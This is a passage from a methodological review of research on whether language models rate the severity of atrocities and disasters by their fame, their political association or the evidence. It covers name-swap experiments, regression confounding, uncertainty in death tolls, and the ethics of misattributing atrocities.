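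The best evidence that knowledge of a disaster raises false alarms comes from tests on disasters the models did not recognise. Chen and colleagues took images from four disasters in 2025 and 2026 and tested each model only on those it failed to recognise when asked in text. In the open-weight models, the false alarm rate was 5.9 per cent with no name, 3.6 per cent with the true place and date, and 23.7 per cent when the same images carried the places and dates of five well-known disasters. In the proprietary models, the three rates were 1.4, 3.5 and 7.3 per cent. All four disasters had destroyed or damaged buildings, so the difference came from what the models had learned about the named disasters rather than from whether a disaster had happened.

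Four disasters is a small sample, and the researchers did not add or remove knowledge from any model, which would have been a more direct test. But two other patterns support the same conclusion. Across 17 models from three families, the effect grew by 11 points for every tenfold increase in model size, presumably because larger models remember more. The effect was also 10.6 points in languages with large Wikipedia editions, compared with 2.1 points in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, although this gap may also arise because models understand questions in those four languages less well.

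Larger models may still give biased severity ratings. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models relied more on their own figures when they compared rivers or cities, which suggests that the popularity heuristic will weaken as models improve. In the disaster study, however, the model's own knowledge caused the error, so a better-informed model could be more biased.

### Where the name enters the answer

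A place name could mislead a model by changing what information it extracts from the image or how it uses that information. To test which, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell damaged from intact areas using only the internal activity of the ten open-weight models. The classifiers did equally well with and without the name, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore still contained the information needed for a correct answer when they gave a wrong one.

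The researchers then blocked attention to the name and date in the nine models in which the name had increased false alarms. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use earlier words when it processes later ones. Blocking it only at the point where the answer begins changed the false-alarm rate by at most 1.9 percentage points. Also blocking it while the models processed the question lowered the rate from 32.8 to 11.3 per cent, slightly below the 13.6 per cent without any name. The name therefore affected how the models processed the question, mostly in their middle layers, before they reached an answer.

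The yes-or-no answers showed only part of this influence. The name and date made "yes" more probable for 80.5 per cent of the images of intact areas, but changed the answer from no to yes for only 22 per cent. Whole-number severity scores could hide a similar shift, because a famous name might make a 9 more likely while the model still answers 8.

Leaving out the name may not be enough either, because a model can guess the place. The researchers showed models 204 images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries and asked in separate prompts where each was and whether it showed damage. When the open-weight models wrongly placed an image from a country without a recent war in one that had had a war, they reported damage 19.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent when they placed it in another country without one. Ukraine accounted for 58 per cent of the wrong guesses. This result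 is only a correlation, and dry landscapes were even more strongly associated with false reports of damage. Still, it suggests that a model might recognise an atrocity from an anonymous description, and that this might affect its rating.

### What the safeguards cost

Chen and colleagues tested several safeguards against the effect of the place name and date on judgments, including telling the model to ignore the name. Without any safeguard, the effect was 14.5 points.

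| Safeguard | Remaining effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the image | 3.3 points | Detection of real damage fell by 21.3 points |
| Withholding damage reports with less than 95 per cent confidence | 4.0 points | Detection fell by 20.8 points, and 26.2 per cent of cases had no answer |
| Requiring five answers to agree | 13.0 points | 17.3 per cent of cases had no answer |
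| Majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 points | Little benefit |
| Withholding answers that changed with the name | None, by design | 16.5 per cent of cases had no answer |
| Adding a damage detector's estimate | 8.2 or 9.4 points, depending on the detector | Requires a separate detector |
| Adding the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 points | Requires the correct answer |

Telling models to use only the image reduced the effect mostly by making them report less damage of any kind. Letting them answer "unsure" and having them criticise their own answers had the same drawback, lowering detection by 20.0 and 14.6 points respectively. Asking them to describe the visible damage first reduced the effect by 5 points, but partly because false alarms rose when the prompt had no name. Simply telling them to answer carefully made the effect slightly larger.

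Repeating the question and polling several models failed to correct the errors, because each model repeated its mistakes and the models shared many of them. Agreement between models about the severity of an atrocity would therefore be weak evidence that fame had not influenced their judgments. The models were also almost as confident in false alarms caused by the name (median stated confidence of 85 out of 100) as in correct detections (90).

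Tools reduced the effect more, with a smaller loss in detection. Twenty-one of the models could run a damage detector. The effect fell from 16.2 points to 6.0 when the researchers told these models to weigh the detector's estimate together with the image, and to 7.8 when the researchers told them to use their own judgment. Detection fell by 4.3 points across the two versions. Training on satellite images did not reliably reduce the effect. In GeoChat, a model adapted for such images, the effect was six times as large as in the model it was based on.

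In the last row of the table, which matters most for historical harms, the name raised false alarms by 6.6 points even though the prompt contained the correct answer. Giving scholarly death tolls for both Rwanda and Indonesia should help a model that lacks them, but it might similarly reduce the influence of fame without removing it. The parallel isn't exact, because the prompt presented the damage figure as the output of an automated tool, which gave the models reason to doubt it.

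### Commemoration and credit for inventions

The satellite study measured what models knew about an event, whatever the source of that knowledge. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at commemoration. They chose 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims, such as the radio, which Italians credit to Guglielmo Marconi and Russians to Alexander Popov. In June 2026 they asked eleven models about them in twelve languages. Some questions asked who invented something, while others offered two names. Two language models then recorded which claimants each of the 75,896 answers mentioned, and they agreed 98.4 per cent of the time.

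The researchers gave each claimant a commemoration score from 0 to 8, one point for each of these markers:

- a national holiday or commemorative day
- a banknote or coin
- a postage stamp
- a state monument
- an exhibit in a national museum
- a place in the school curriculum
- a named public institution
- an official campaign or statement

The score counted only recognition in the claimant's home country for the disputed invention, so Isaac Newton scored 0 for calculus. The researchers also ranked each claimant's "power", or how much that person dominates writing about the dispute.

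Asking in the language of a claimant's country multiplied the odds that the answer would mention that claimant by 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), after adjusting for commemoration, power, the length of the answer and the form of the question. That ratio would raise a 50 per cent chance of a mention to 64 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance only to 94 per cent. Averaged over all the claimants, the gain was 6.3 percentage points.

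| Claimant | Markers | Mentions in own language | Mentions in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | 8 | 85 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | 5 | 98 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | 6 | 81 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | 0 | 71 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Jost Bürgi (logarithms) | 0 | 98 per cent | 88 per cent |
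| Nicolae Paulescu (insulin) | 3 | 68 per cent | 69 per cent |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | 8 | 99 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | 0 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

The advantage of a claimant's own language grew with commemoration. Each commemoration marker multiplied the odds ratio by 1.11, so the ratio for someone with all eight markers would be about 1.11⁸ ≈ 2.3 times the ratio for someone with none. The confidence interval for one marker runs from 1.01 to 1.22, which gives a range of 1.1 to 4.9 for all eight. Commemoration probably strengthens the effect of language, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

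Commemoration isn't necessary for the effect. Choe Yun-ui and Jost Bürgi had no markers, yet models mentioned Choe 11 points more often in Korean and Bürgi 9 points more often in German. Choe's lack of markers is a little misleading, because Korea commemorates its early printing through a surviving book, the *Jikji*, and the city of Cheongju rather than through him. Bürgi is the clearer example. Guey and colleagues suggest that the effect depends more broadly on what has been written in a national language, and that commemoration is one source of such writing. They tested a simple version of this by controlling for the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. The odds ratio for language fell only from 1.59 to 1.50, though one encyclopedia article is a poor measure of everything a country has written about someone.

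The questions that offered two names provide the most useful evidence on the effect of commemoration itself. Across all claimants, the commemoration score had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with how often answers included a claimant the question had offered, compared with 0.47 for power. Among claimants with low power, however, the correlation with commemoration was 0.80. The researchers conclude that commemoration matters most where prominence doesn't already determine the outcome.

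That conclusion is uncertain because the published data list only nine low-power claimants with a commemoration score. With nine cases, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.95. The pattern also disappears in the overall rates of mention in other languages, which have a rank correlation of only about 0.07 with commemoration for the same nine people, partly because Bürgi has no markers but a very high rate. The overall rates are an imperfect check because questions offered claimants less often in disputes with many rivals, but they are a reason not to rely on the 0.80.

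A more serious problem is that nobody measured how strong each inventor's claim was. A country may build more monuments to an inventor with a stronger claim, and a model may mention that inventor for the same reason. The comparison between commemorated and uncommemorated claimants therefore doesn't hold the facts fixed, but the comparison between languages does, because the historical record is the same whether someone asks about Popov in Russian or in English.

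The outcome is also different, because the study measures whether models mention an inventor, not how they rate one. This is more relevant to the step before a rating, since a model asked for the worst atrocities of the twentieth century can rate only the ones it lists. Models presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor in 11.2 per cent of answers when the question named nobody, but in only 3.1 per cent when it offered two names. A question that names both Rwanda and Indonesia would therefore miss one way obscurity could matter, because the model can't leave Indonesia out.

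The language of a question could also affect which version of an event a model presents. The official monument in Jakarta honours the murdered officers, so asking about 1965 in Indonesian might lead a model to emphasise the officers' murders more than asking in English would, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Fame or political reputation

A model can overpredict escalation in countries that get little news coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* compared the number of English-language news articles with the number of recorded conflict events in 22 countries. Myanmar had 0.29 articles for each event and Israel had 63.9. The study then had two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, predict from a country's name and a date whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level. Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 test cases from the least covered countries,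 but only 53 escalated. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most covered countries and was right in 115 of them.

The forecasts may simply reflect what the models had learned about which countries were at war. That would explain why alarm was highest for the most neglected wars, which looks like the opposite of a salience effect. A country can have a high ratio of articles to events because it gets heavy coverage or because very little happens there. The most covered group included Poland and Belarus, which had almost no conflict events, while the least covered included Somalia, Yemen and Myanmar. Adding recent event counts to the prompt made both models' forecasts worse overall, so their forecasts depended more on a country's reputation than on the evidence in the prompt.

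In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) controlled the facts much more tightly. They wrote 61 scenarios about genocide, war crimes and other violations of international law and swapped the two countries in each. In one version, Russian forces in 2028 drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, including 42 children. In the other, Ukrainian forces do the same to Russians. Everything else is identical, including the invented name of the town. The researchers set the scenarios in the future so that none could match a real event.

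The study used 16 pairs of countries in conflict or political tension and 16 control pairs. Half of the control pairs were fictional countries, and the other half were real countries without a recent dispute, such as France and Germany. Seven open-weight models classified each act under international law, defended the attacker, argued for the target, or rated the severity from 1 to 10. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each pair on wording, severity, arguments, legal standards and assignment of responsibility, and gave the pair a total score from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

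All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Much of the raw score came from inconsistency unrelated to the countries. In a sample of the conflict and tension scenarios, rewording the opening sentence without changing the countries still produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 for swapping the countries, so the swap itself added 1.24 points. It added 0.57 in the control scenarios, so even politically neutral names made some difference.

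The severity ratings are the most relevant result, because models had to consider scale, intent and the impact on civilians, which overlap with the factors the ICC prosecutor uses. The two ratings of the same act differed by 0.37 points on average for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.22 for the controls. The difference was larger for the conflict pairs in every model, but an extra 0.15 points on a ten-point scale is small. It may be an underestimate, since the median rating was 10, which left little room for ratings to differ. The averages are also of absolute differences, so they don't show whose victims received the higher ratings.

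Several results suggest that political association matters more than fame. The control pairs were drawn from the United States, Canada, France and Germany, which are among the most written-about countries in the world, yet models treated these pairs more evenly than the pairs in conflict. Answers that favoured one side usually favoured Ukraine over Russia, South Korea over North Korea and the United States over China. Fame can't easily explain this, because all of these countries are well known. The two Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China, while the other five models, including another Chinese one, were not. Differences in developers' training methods are a more likely cause than how often people write about China.

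Fame could still affect how large the difference is. The average score was 5.24 for Russia and Ukraine but 2.89 for Ethiopia and Eritrea, a much less publicised conflict. Abboud and colleagues mention both prominence in the training text and special safeguards as possible reasons. We can't separate the two explanations here, because the most famous conflicts are also among the most politically sensitive.

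Knowledge of real events also affected some answers. In 22.3 per cent of the conflict and tension pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false or disputed a country's status in one version but not the other. Its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when the researchers excluded pairs with any such rejection. A model that has learned who invaded whom may accept one version as plausible and dispute the other, despite instructions to judge both as stated.

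Some of the apparent favouritism may have come from Claude, which judged the answers. When the researchers hid the countries' names from it, the share of uneven answers that favoured Iran over Israel rose from 13 to 36 per cent, much closer to an even split. Overall scores barely changed, so the finding of unequal treatment is more reliable than the list of favoured countries.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) used a related design with real history, giving models two countries' conflicting accounts of the same event and asking them to evaluate both. Because both accounts concern the same event, its fame can't explain a preference between them. A preference would suggest political association or a real difference in accuracy. Fame and political association are harder to separate when comparing Rwanda and Indonesia. The Indonesian victims were mostly communists or people accused of being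 communists, and the United States supported the army that killed them. A lower score for Indonesia could therefore come from obscurity, from how English-language writers have portrayed communists, or from both.

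## How to test whether severity ratings follow evidence or fame

Researchers need a test that separates the effect of obscurity from the effects of politics and real differences between events. The simplest test, checking whether a model gives higher severity ratings to atrocities mentioned more often in its training text, can't do this. Those atrocities would almost certainly score higher, but politics or real differences between the events could explain the result without any influence from fame.

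### Why a raw correlation proves nothing

Severity affects documentation, commemoration and corpus frequency. A massacre that kills more people usually leaves more witnesses, graves and records, and it gives survivors more to commemorate and historians more to write about. Documentation and commemoration also raise corpus frequency.

Suppose a model ignores fame and rates every harm exactly by its severity. If severity and corpus frequency correlate at 0.6, the model's ratings will also correlate with frequency at 0.6, even though fame has no effect on them.

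Politics is another common cause of evidence and publicity, since the governments that came to power in Rwanda and Indonesia shaped both. It can also affect a rating directly, for instance if a model has learned to treat communists as less sympathetic victims.

### A regression and its variables

A regression estimates how ratings change with one variable while the others stay the same:

rating = b₀ + b₁ log(deaths) + b₂ nature + b₃ manner + b₄ impact + b₅ documentation + b₆ log(1 + mentions) + b₇ commemoration + error

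The coefficient b₆ is the estimate of the salience effect. With logarithms to base 10, a value of 0.2 would mean that an event with 100 times as many mentions scores 0.4 points higher. Researchers could code the variables like this:

| Variable | Coding | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Middle scholarly estimate, with the low and high ones | Estimates may cover different periods or victims |
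| Nature, manner, impact | 1 to 5 for each, from written definitions | Coders may know the famous events better |
| Documentation | One point each for perpetrators' records, court findings, a demographic estimate, exhumations and archived testimony | Counting books would measure salience instead |
| Mentions | Total under all the event's names | Ambiguous or missing names |
| Commemoration | One point for each holiday, monument, museum or similar marker | Some markers honour the perpetrators' side |

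Human coders should rate nature, manner and impact, because a language model might introduce the bias the regression is meant to detect. They should work from summaries without names and record whether they recognised the event. The five defined levels in *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* are a useful template, provided researchers also measure how often coders agree before they discuss their answers.

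Commemoration raises the number of mentions, but the regression holds mentions fixed, so the commemoration coefficient, b₇, measures only commemoration's other effects on ratings. To estimate commemoration's total effect, researchers would have to leave mentions out. The regression should also include whether a court has found genocide and which political side the victims were on, since either could affect ratings independently of fame.

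### How errors in measuring severity can look like fame

Even with all these controls, the regression can find a salience effect that doesn't exist. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this using ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulated data, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed it, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the rough ratings left a false link 92 per cent of the time.

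For atrocities, estimated severity is like the rough heat rating. Let S be true severity and F be log frequency, each with a variance of 1, and let them correlate at *r*. Researchers observe only M = S + e, where the error e has variance *v* and is unrelated to S or F. The model rates each harm exactly by S. In a regression of ratings on M and F, the coefficient on frequency is:

b_F = [Var(M) Cov(S, F) − Cov(M, F) Cov(S, M)] / [Var(M) Var(F) − Cov(M, F)²]

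Var(M) is 1 + v, Var(F) is 1, Cov(S, M) is 1, and the other two covariances are both *r*. Substituting these gives:

b_F = [(1 + v)r − r] / (1 + v − r²) = rv / (1 + v − r²)

If *r* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.25, the coefficient is 0.15 / 0.89, or about 0.17, when it should be zero. This happens because fame is a clue to severity. When two events have the same estimated severity, the researchers are more likely to have underestimated the severity of the more famous one.

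With an error variance of 0.25, 80 per cent of the variance in the measure reflects true severity, a reliability that Westfall and Yarkoni describe as conventionally acceptable in psychology. A larger sample makes the false finding more likely. If the variables are normally distributed, the false coefficient in this example would be statistically significant about half the time with 35 events and about nine times in ten with 100. Real ratings also vary at random, so it would take more events to reach those rates.

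Adding more control variables may not solve the problem either. Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, used data from a respected survey to "prove" a highly implausible hypothesis about drug use, despite controlling for more than 20 other variables. Press also simulated a single unmeasured factor that affected many correlated controls, and a false association persisted even as more controls were added. Political interest in an event could be such a factor, since it affects trials, museums and research funding all at once.

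Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that include the measurement error explicitly. When there is only one measure of severity, they suggest assuming a range of reliabilities and checking whether the conclusion changes. With standardised variables and only two predictors, the correction is:

corrected b_F = b_F − b_M × q(1 − α) / (α − q²)

Here α is the reliability of the severity measure, *q* is its correlation with frequency, and b_M is its coefficient. As a made-up example, suppose a study finds that b_F is 0.20, b_M is 0.70 and *q* is 0.55.

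| Assumed reliability | Corrected coefficient on frequency |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 |

A researcher confident that the reliability was at least 0.9 could report a salience effect. If the reliability were 0.8, the effect would almost disappear, and at 0.7 famous harms would seem to score lower than they should.

### How wrong death tolls can be

Death tolls are the easiest part of severity to measure, and even they contain large errors. Adam (2008), in *The History of Violence and the State in Indonesia*, lists estimates for the killings of 1965-66 ranging from 78,000 (the government's fact-finding commission) to 1,000,000 (the army's security command). A member of the commission later said it had interviewed only a handful of people in a few cities, and the true figure was probably about ten times the commission's.

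Another estimate, 430,590, is the average of the figures in 39 books and articles. If several writers repeated the same figure, the average counts it several times. Repetition would then affect the measure of severity as well as that of fame. According to *New Findings on the Indonesian Killings of 1965–66* (2017), the consensus of about 500,000 deaths rested entirely on anecdotal accounts. That study uses census data instead, with East Java as its example.

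In Rwanda, the errors also depended on people's incentives. Verpoorten found that the 1991 census undercounted Tutsi by about 5 per cent in Butare but 56 per cent in Byumba, compared with local records. After the genocide the incentive reversed, because a fund for survivors gave people a reason to identify as Tutsi. This may have inflated later counts of survivors.

*The underreported death toll of wars* estimated the errors in the UCDP database of violent events. Thirteen of the people who code its events judged how likely the true toll was to fall within various ranges, given the recorded toll. On average, they expected the true toll to be about double the recorded one for events with one recorded death and about 30 per cent higher for events with 100. Above 23,000 recorded deaths, they expected the recorded toll to be slightly too high.

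The researchers applied these judgments to the wars in Syria and Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022. Their estimate for Syria was almost 60 per cent above the recorded total, with little spread. Their estimate for Ethiopia was close to the recorded total, with about a 10 per cent chance that the true figure was at least 10,000 higher and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 lower. They attribute the narrower spread for Syria to better information, but the model they chose doesn't include the quality of information. The difference in spread probably comes from the size of the events, since Syria had many small ones and a single event accounted for 75,340 of the deaths in Ethiopia.

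The effect of poor information therefore remains unmeasured. In discussion, the coders said that deaths are considerably under-reported where the press isn't free, but they couldn't say by how much. If the tolls of obscure events are too low, the error rises with frequency. Let *c* be the covariance between the two. The coefficient becomes:

b_F = (rv − c) / (1 + v − (r + c)²)

With the same *r* and *v* as before and a *c* of 0.25, it is −0.19. A model that followed true severity would then seem to underrate famous harms, because the obscure harms were worse than their recorded tolls implied. This kind of error could hide a real salience effect.

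A model can't learn true tolls that nobody has recorded, so the error that matters is the difference between the figures in the researchers' table and the figures the model learned from. A model trained mostly on official speeches may have learned that more than a million people died in Rwanda, and might rate the killings by that figure.

Comparing only events with similar tolls can make errors in the toll estimates larger relative to the true differences between events. Suppose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.4, which is 0.15 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the true tolls in a broad sample have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, *v* is only about 0.02. In a sample of similar events with a standard deviation of 0.3, *v* is (0.15 / 0.3)², or 0.25. Severity and frequency would probably be less closely related in the narrower sample, which would partly offset the effect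 of the larger relative error.

The UCDP researchers also released software that draws plausible death tolls for any event in their database. Rerunning the regression with many draws would show how much the result depends on uncertain tolls. It would not remove the bias, because each draw contains its own random error. The database starts in 1989, so it doesn't cover Indonesia in 1965.

### The same evidence under different names

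An experiment avoids most of these problems because researchers can change an event's name while keeping the evidence the same. They would write a one-page file on each event, covering the death toll and its uncertainty, the methods, the victims, who gave the orders and what happened afterwards. A model would then rate each file with the event's real name, with another event's name, with an invented name, and with no name. The researchers would instruct it to judge only the facts in the file.

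The researchers assign the names, so true severity can't explain a difference between two ratings of the same file. This means they don't need to measure severity.

The wording of the label affects the result. In their study of satellite images, Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of label. The country, the coordinates or the date alone raised false reports of damage by less than 2 percentage points, the place name by 6.5 and the name of the disaster by 14.2. A test that uses the label "Indonesia" may therefore miss an effect that "the Indonesian killings of 1965-66" would reveal. The labels should also have the same form. If one contains "genocide" and another contains "killings", the test measures the effect of the legal category as well as that of fame.

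The invented name is important because a file without a name isn't a neutral baseline. Chen and colleagues tested open-weight models on images of undamaged residential areas. The models reported damage in 12.8 per cent of answers when the prompt named no country, but in 3.3 per cent when it named a country without a recent war. Even an uninformative name can affect a score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave models the same documents under different filenames, and an exploratory check found that a document scored higher with a person's name on it than without a name.

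That study also shows why researchers should report results for each file. Gemini scored documents labelled "Chen" and "Sergey" almost equally on average, but the "Chen" label gained 0.24 points on one document and lost 0.35 on another. With only four documents, we can't tell how common such reversals are. Having a model rate one file a thousand times would give a precise score for that file but little information about atrocities in general.

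*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) offers three measures for tests that hide names: the average fall in score, the rank correlation between the original and new scores, and the share of cases in which the score falls by more than two points. The paper interprets a high rank correlation as a sign that a model relies on names consistently, but a model that ignored names completely would also produce one. The rank correlation is therefore informative only alongside the other two measures.

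Several other details would affect the result:

- **Wording and language.** Each condition needs several phrasings, ideally in several languages, because the moralising that Makhortykh and colleagues recorded varied with both.
- **Room to move.** Researchers should try the files out first and include some less extreme harms, so that the scores don't bunch at 10.
- **Hidden shifts.** With open models, researchers can calculate the average score from the probability of each possible answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, models' knowledge of a disaster correlated at 0.78 with the shift in these probabilities, but at only 0.58 with the change in false alarms.
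- **Explanations.** The model should explain its score afterwards, because a high score can accompany a misleading account. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* gives the example of a response that describes a genocide as "population displacement during conflict".

### A worked example

Suppose file A describes a famous massacre and file B an obscure one. The table shows a model's average severity ratings when it rates each file in a separate prompt. All the numbers are invented.

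| Name in the prompt | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous massacre | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Obscure massacre | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Invented name | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| No name | 8.7 | 8.2 |

Under their real names, A scores 8.9 and B scores 8.1, a gap of 0.8. The part that comes from the names is the average change when a file keeps its facts but gets the famous name:

name effect = ½[(8.9 − 8.6) + (8.5 − 8.1)] = 0.35

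The part that comes from the facts is the average difference between the files under the same name:

file effect = ½[(8.9 − 8.5) + (8.6 − 8.1)] = 0.45

The two parts add up to the original gap, and in this example the names account for a little under half of it. The obscure and invented names produce almost the same scores, which suggests that the famous name raises ratings rather than that the obscure one lowers them.

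In joint rating, both files share one prompt. Suppose file A scores 9.3 and file B scores 7.9 under their real names, but A scores 8.4 and B scores 9.0 when the names are swapped. The name effect is then 1.0 and the file effect is 0.4. The names determine which massacre the model rates as more severe, whereas in separate prompts A scored higher under either name.

Researchers should also ask the model to rate each event from its name alone, without a file. If the famous name scores 9.4 and the obscure one 7.9, the name effect is 1.5 points, and supplying the file reduces it to 0.35, about a quarter of its original size. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check. Given a disaster's place and date but no image, models predicted damage 80.3 per cent of the time. Adding an image of intact buildings reduced this to 23.9 per cent.

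If repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the name effect for this pair is 0.6 / √n, where *n* is the number of answers in each cell. With 144 answers per cell, the standard error is 0.05, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.35.

A name effect shows that the name influenced the score, but not that fame was the reason. The name may also lead the model to draw on real facts that the file left out, or on a political position. Famous atrocities also tend to be graver, so a model might raise the score because of the named event's actual severity rather than its fame. Researchers could test many names and see whether the effect rises with frequency, but they would have to control for the severity of the named events, which brings back the measurement problem. Comparing a well-known name and a little-known name for the same event would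 help, because the event's severity is the same under both.

### When a model recognises a disguised event

Removing the name may not hide which event a file describes. A file about an army that killed half a million suspected communists in five months could hardly describe anywhere but Indonesia. If the model identifies the event, the condition without a name effectively repeats the condition with the real name.

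Researchers can check whether a model recognises the event described in a file by asking it to name the event in a separate prompt. They can then compare ratings of the same file from several models, some of which recognise the event and some of which don't. This is better than discarding the recognised files, which would leave mostly obscure events. If recognition matters, the models that recognise the event should rate it differently from those that don't, though other differences between the models could also affect their ratings.

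Changing dates, places and the names of groups makes a model less likely to recognize an atrocity, but some of those details may matter to severity. Replacing "communists" with "members of a political party" removes part of the motive as well as a clue to the country. An alternative is to use entirely fictional atrocities with no real names attached. That would eliminate recognition, but also fame, so fictional cases are more useful for checking whether a model responds sensibly to death tolls and methods.

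### The ethics of false attributions

Putting one atrocity's name on another's file creates a false account of real victims and sometimes accuses real people of crimes they did not commit. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers* explains that a reliable toll for Rwanda matters partly because it helps counter denials and exaggerations. A file that gave the Rwandan genocide a much lower toll would be the kind of document deniers look for, and it could end up on the web or in a later model's training text.

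Researchers can reduce the risk by labelling every stored page as fictional, publishing only the template, and using models whose providers don't train on prompts. They should tell human coders that the names are false before showing them the swapped files. Survivor groups may object to the test for reasons the researchers haven't considered, so it makes sense to consult these groups first.

Much of the experiment can avoid false attributions by presenting the same file under its real name and under an invented name that makes it plainly fiction. The difference between the two ratings estimates how much the real name adds. However, a model might take a real atrocity more seriously than a fictional one whether or not it is famous. Including obscure real events helps separate the effect of fame from the effect of being real.

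Swapped names may also be less informative with the best models. A model with detailed information about both massacres will detect that the facts are wrong, as the proprietary models in Chen and colleagues' study may have done with mismatched images, and its rating might then reflect how unreliable the file appears. Invented names are probably the better choice unless a pilot study shows that swapped names add something.

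### Changing the training text

No prompt can show that frequency caused a name effect, because well-known names differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Researchers can test this directly only by changing how often an event appears in a model's training data.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, provide a method for doing this. Despite the title, their experiments concern facts such as capital cities, links between pronouns and professions, and exam questions. The method has three steps:

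1. Choose the test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest.
2. Find the training documents that might be responsible.
3. Edit or replace those documents, then retrain from a saved copy of the model, with everything else the same and in the same order.

The experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The first replaced documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the models from learning the facts, but required changing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. Adding documents that contained both halves helped the models learn facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the edits affected the intended facts and not the models'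 general ability.

Another of their experiments is closer to a severity rating because it concerns a bias. The models identified whom a pronoun referred to more accurately when its gender matched a profession's stereotype. When Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions, the bias shrank in both models.

For severity, researchers could invent pairs of massacres with equally grave facts and randomly choose which one of each pair gets more text. The documents could vary as follows:

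| Group | Full accounts | Mentions without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 10 | 0 |
| Famous but thinly described | 10 | 990 |
| Famous and fully described | 1,000 | 0 |

The first two groups contain the same information, so if the second scores higher, the extra mentions caused it. The third group shows what additional accounts contribute. Because the design fixes severity and documentation, it gives the most direct estimate of the salience effect. It also makes no false claims about real victims, as long as the researchers don't release the model.

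The results of such a test might not apply to commercial chatbots. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained their models for only 150 or 500 steps near the start of training, when a model can't yet give a sensible severity rating. It would be more practical to add the invented documents late in the training of a capable open model and then apply the usual post-training. New text added over a short period may still affect a model differently from decades of writing spread through a whole corpus.

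Researchers would also need to repeat each training run. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even identical runs gave different results, which they attribute to the way training is spread across processors, so they ran each condition three or five times. Deleting all real text about Rwanda would also remove much of a model's information about East Africa, the United Nations and international courts, and losing any of this could affect its ratings.

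### What each result would mean

The three routes from frequency to a rating (missing facts, the popularity heuristic and the rating scale) predict different results:

| Test | Missing facts | Popularity heuristic | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between famous and obscure harms when the prompt gives only names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name effect on scores when the prompt includes a full file | No | Yes | Yes |
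| Name effect on which of two files the model calls graver | No | Yes | No |
| Name effect on scores when every point on the scale has a written definition | No | Yes | Smaller |
| Higher scores after extra mentions without facts in training | No | Yes | Possibly |

If missing facts cause the gap in ratings between famous and obscure harms, the gap should also depend on the model's factual errors. The model should give death tolls that are too low, when asked, for the obscure harms it underrates. If it mistakenly gives an obscure harm the higher toll of a better-known event, it should rate that harm too high.

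Asking a model which of two files describes the graver harm separates the popularity heuristic from the effects of the rating scale, because the answer doesn't depend on what a 9 means. Researchers should also swap the names between the files and ask which harm was less grave, to catch a model that just picks the familiar name. Written definitions for each point on the scale test its effects more directly. They should describe what a 5 or a 10 involves without naming any atrocity.

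More than one route could operate at once. For example, a full file might remove most of the gap between the ratings of two harms, while the names still affected the rest. Political association could also produce a name effect, but that effect should depend more on which side of a conflict the victims were on than on the number of mentions, and it shouldn't appear for invented massacres without a political setting.

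To show that there is no salience effect, researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, such as 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The whole confidence interval for the name effect should then fall within that margin, in both separate and joint rating. An interval from −0.08 to 0.06 would meet this standard. A result with an interval from −0.5 to 0.7 would not be statistically significant, but the study would be too small to rule out an effect that matters. The result should also hold for individual files, since opposite effects can cancel out in the average.
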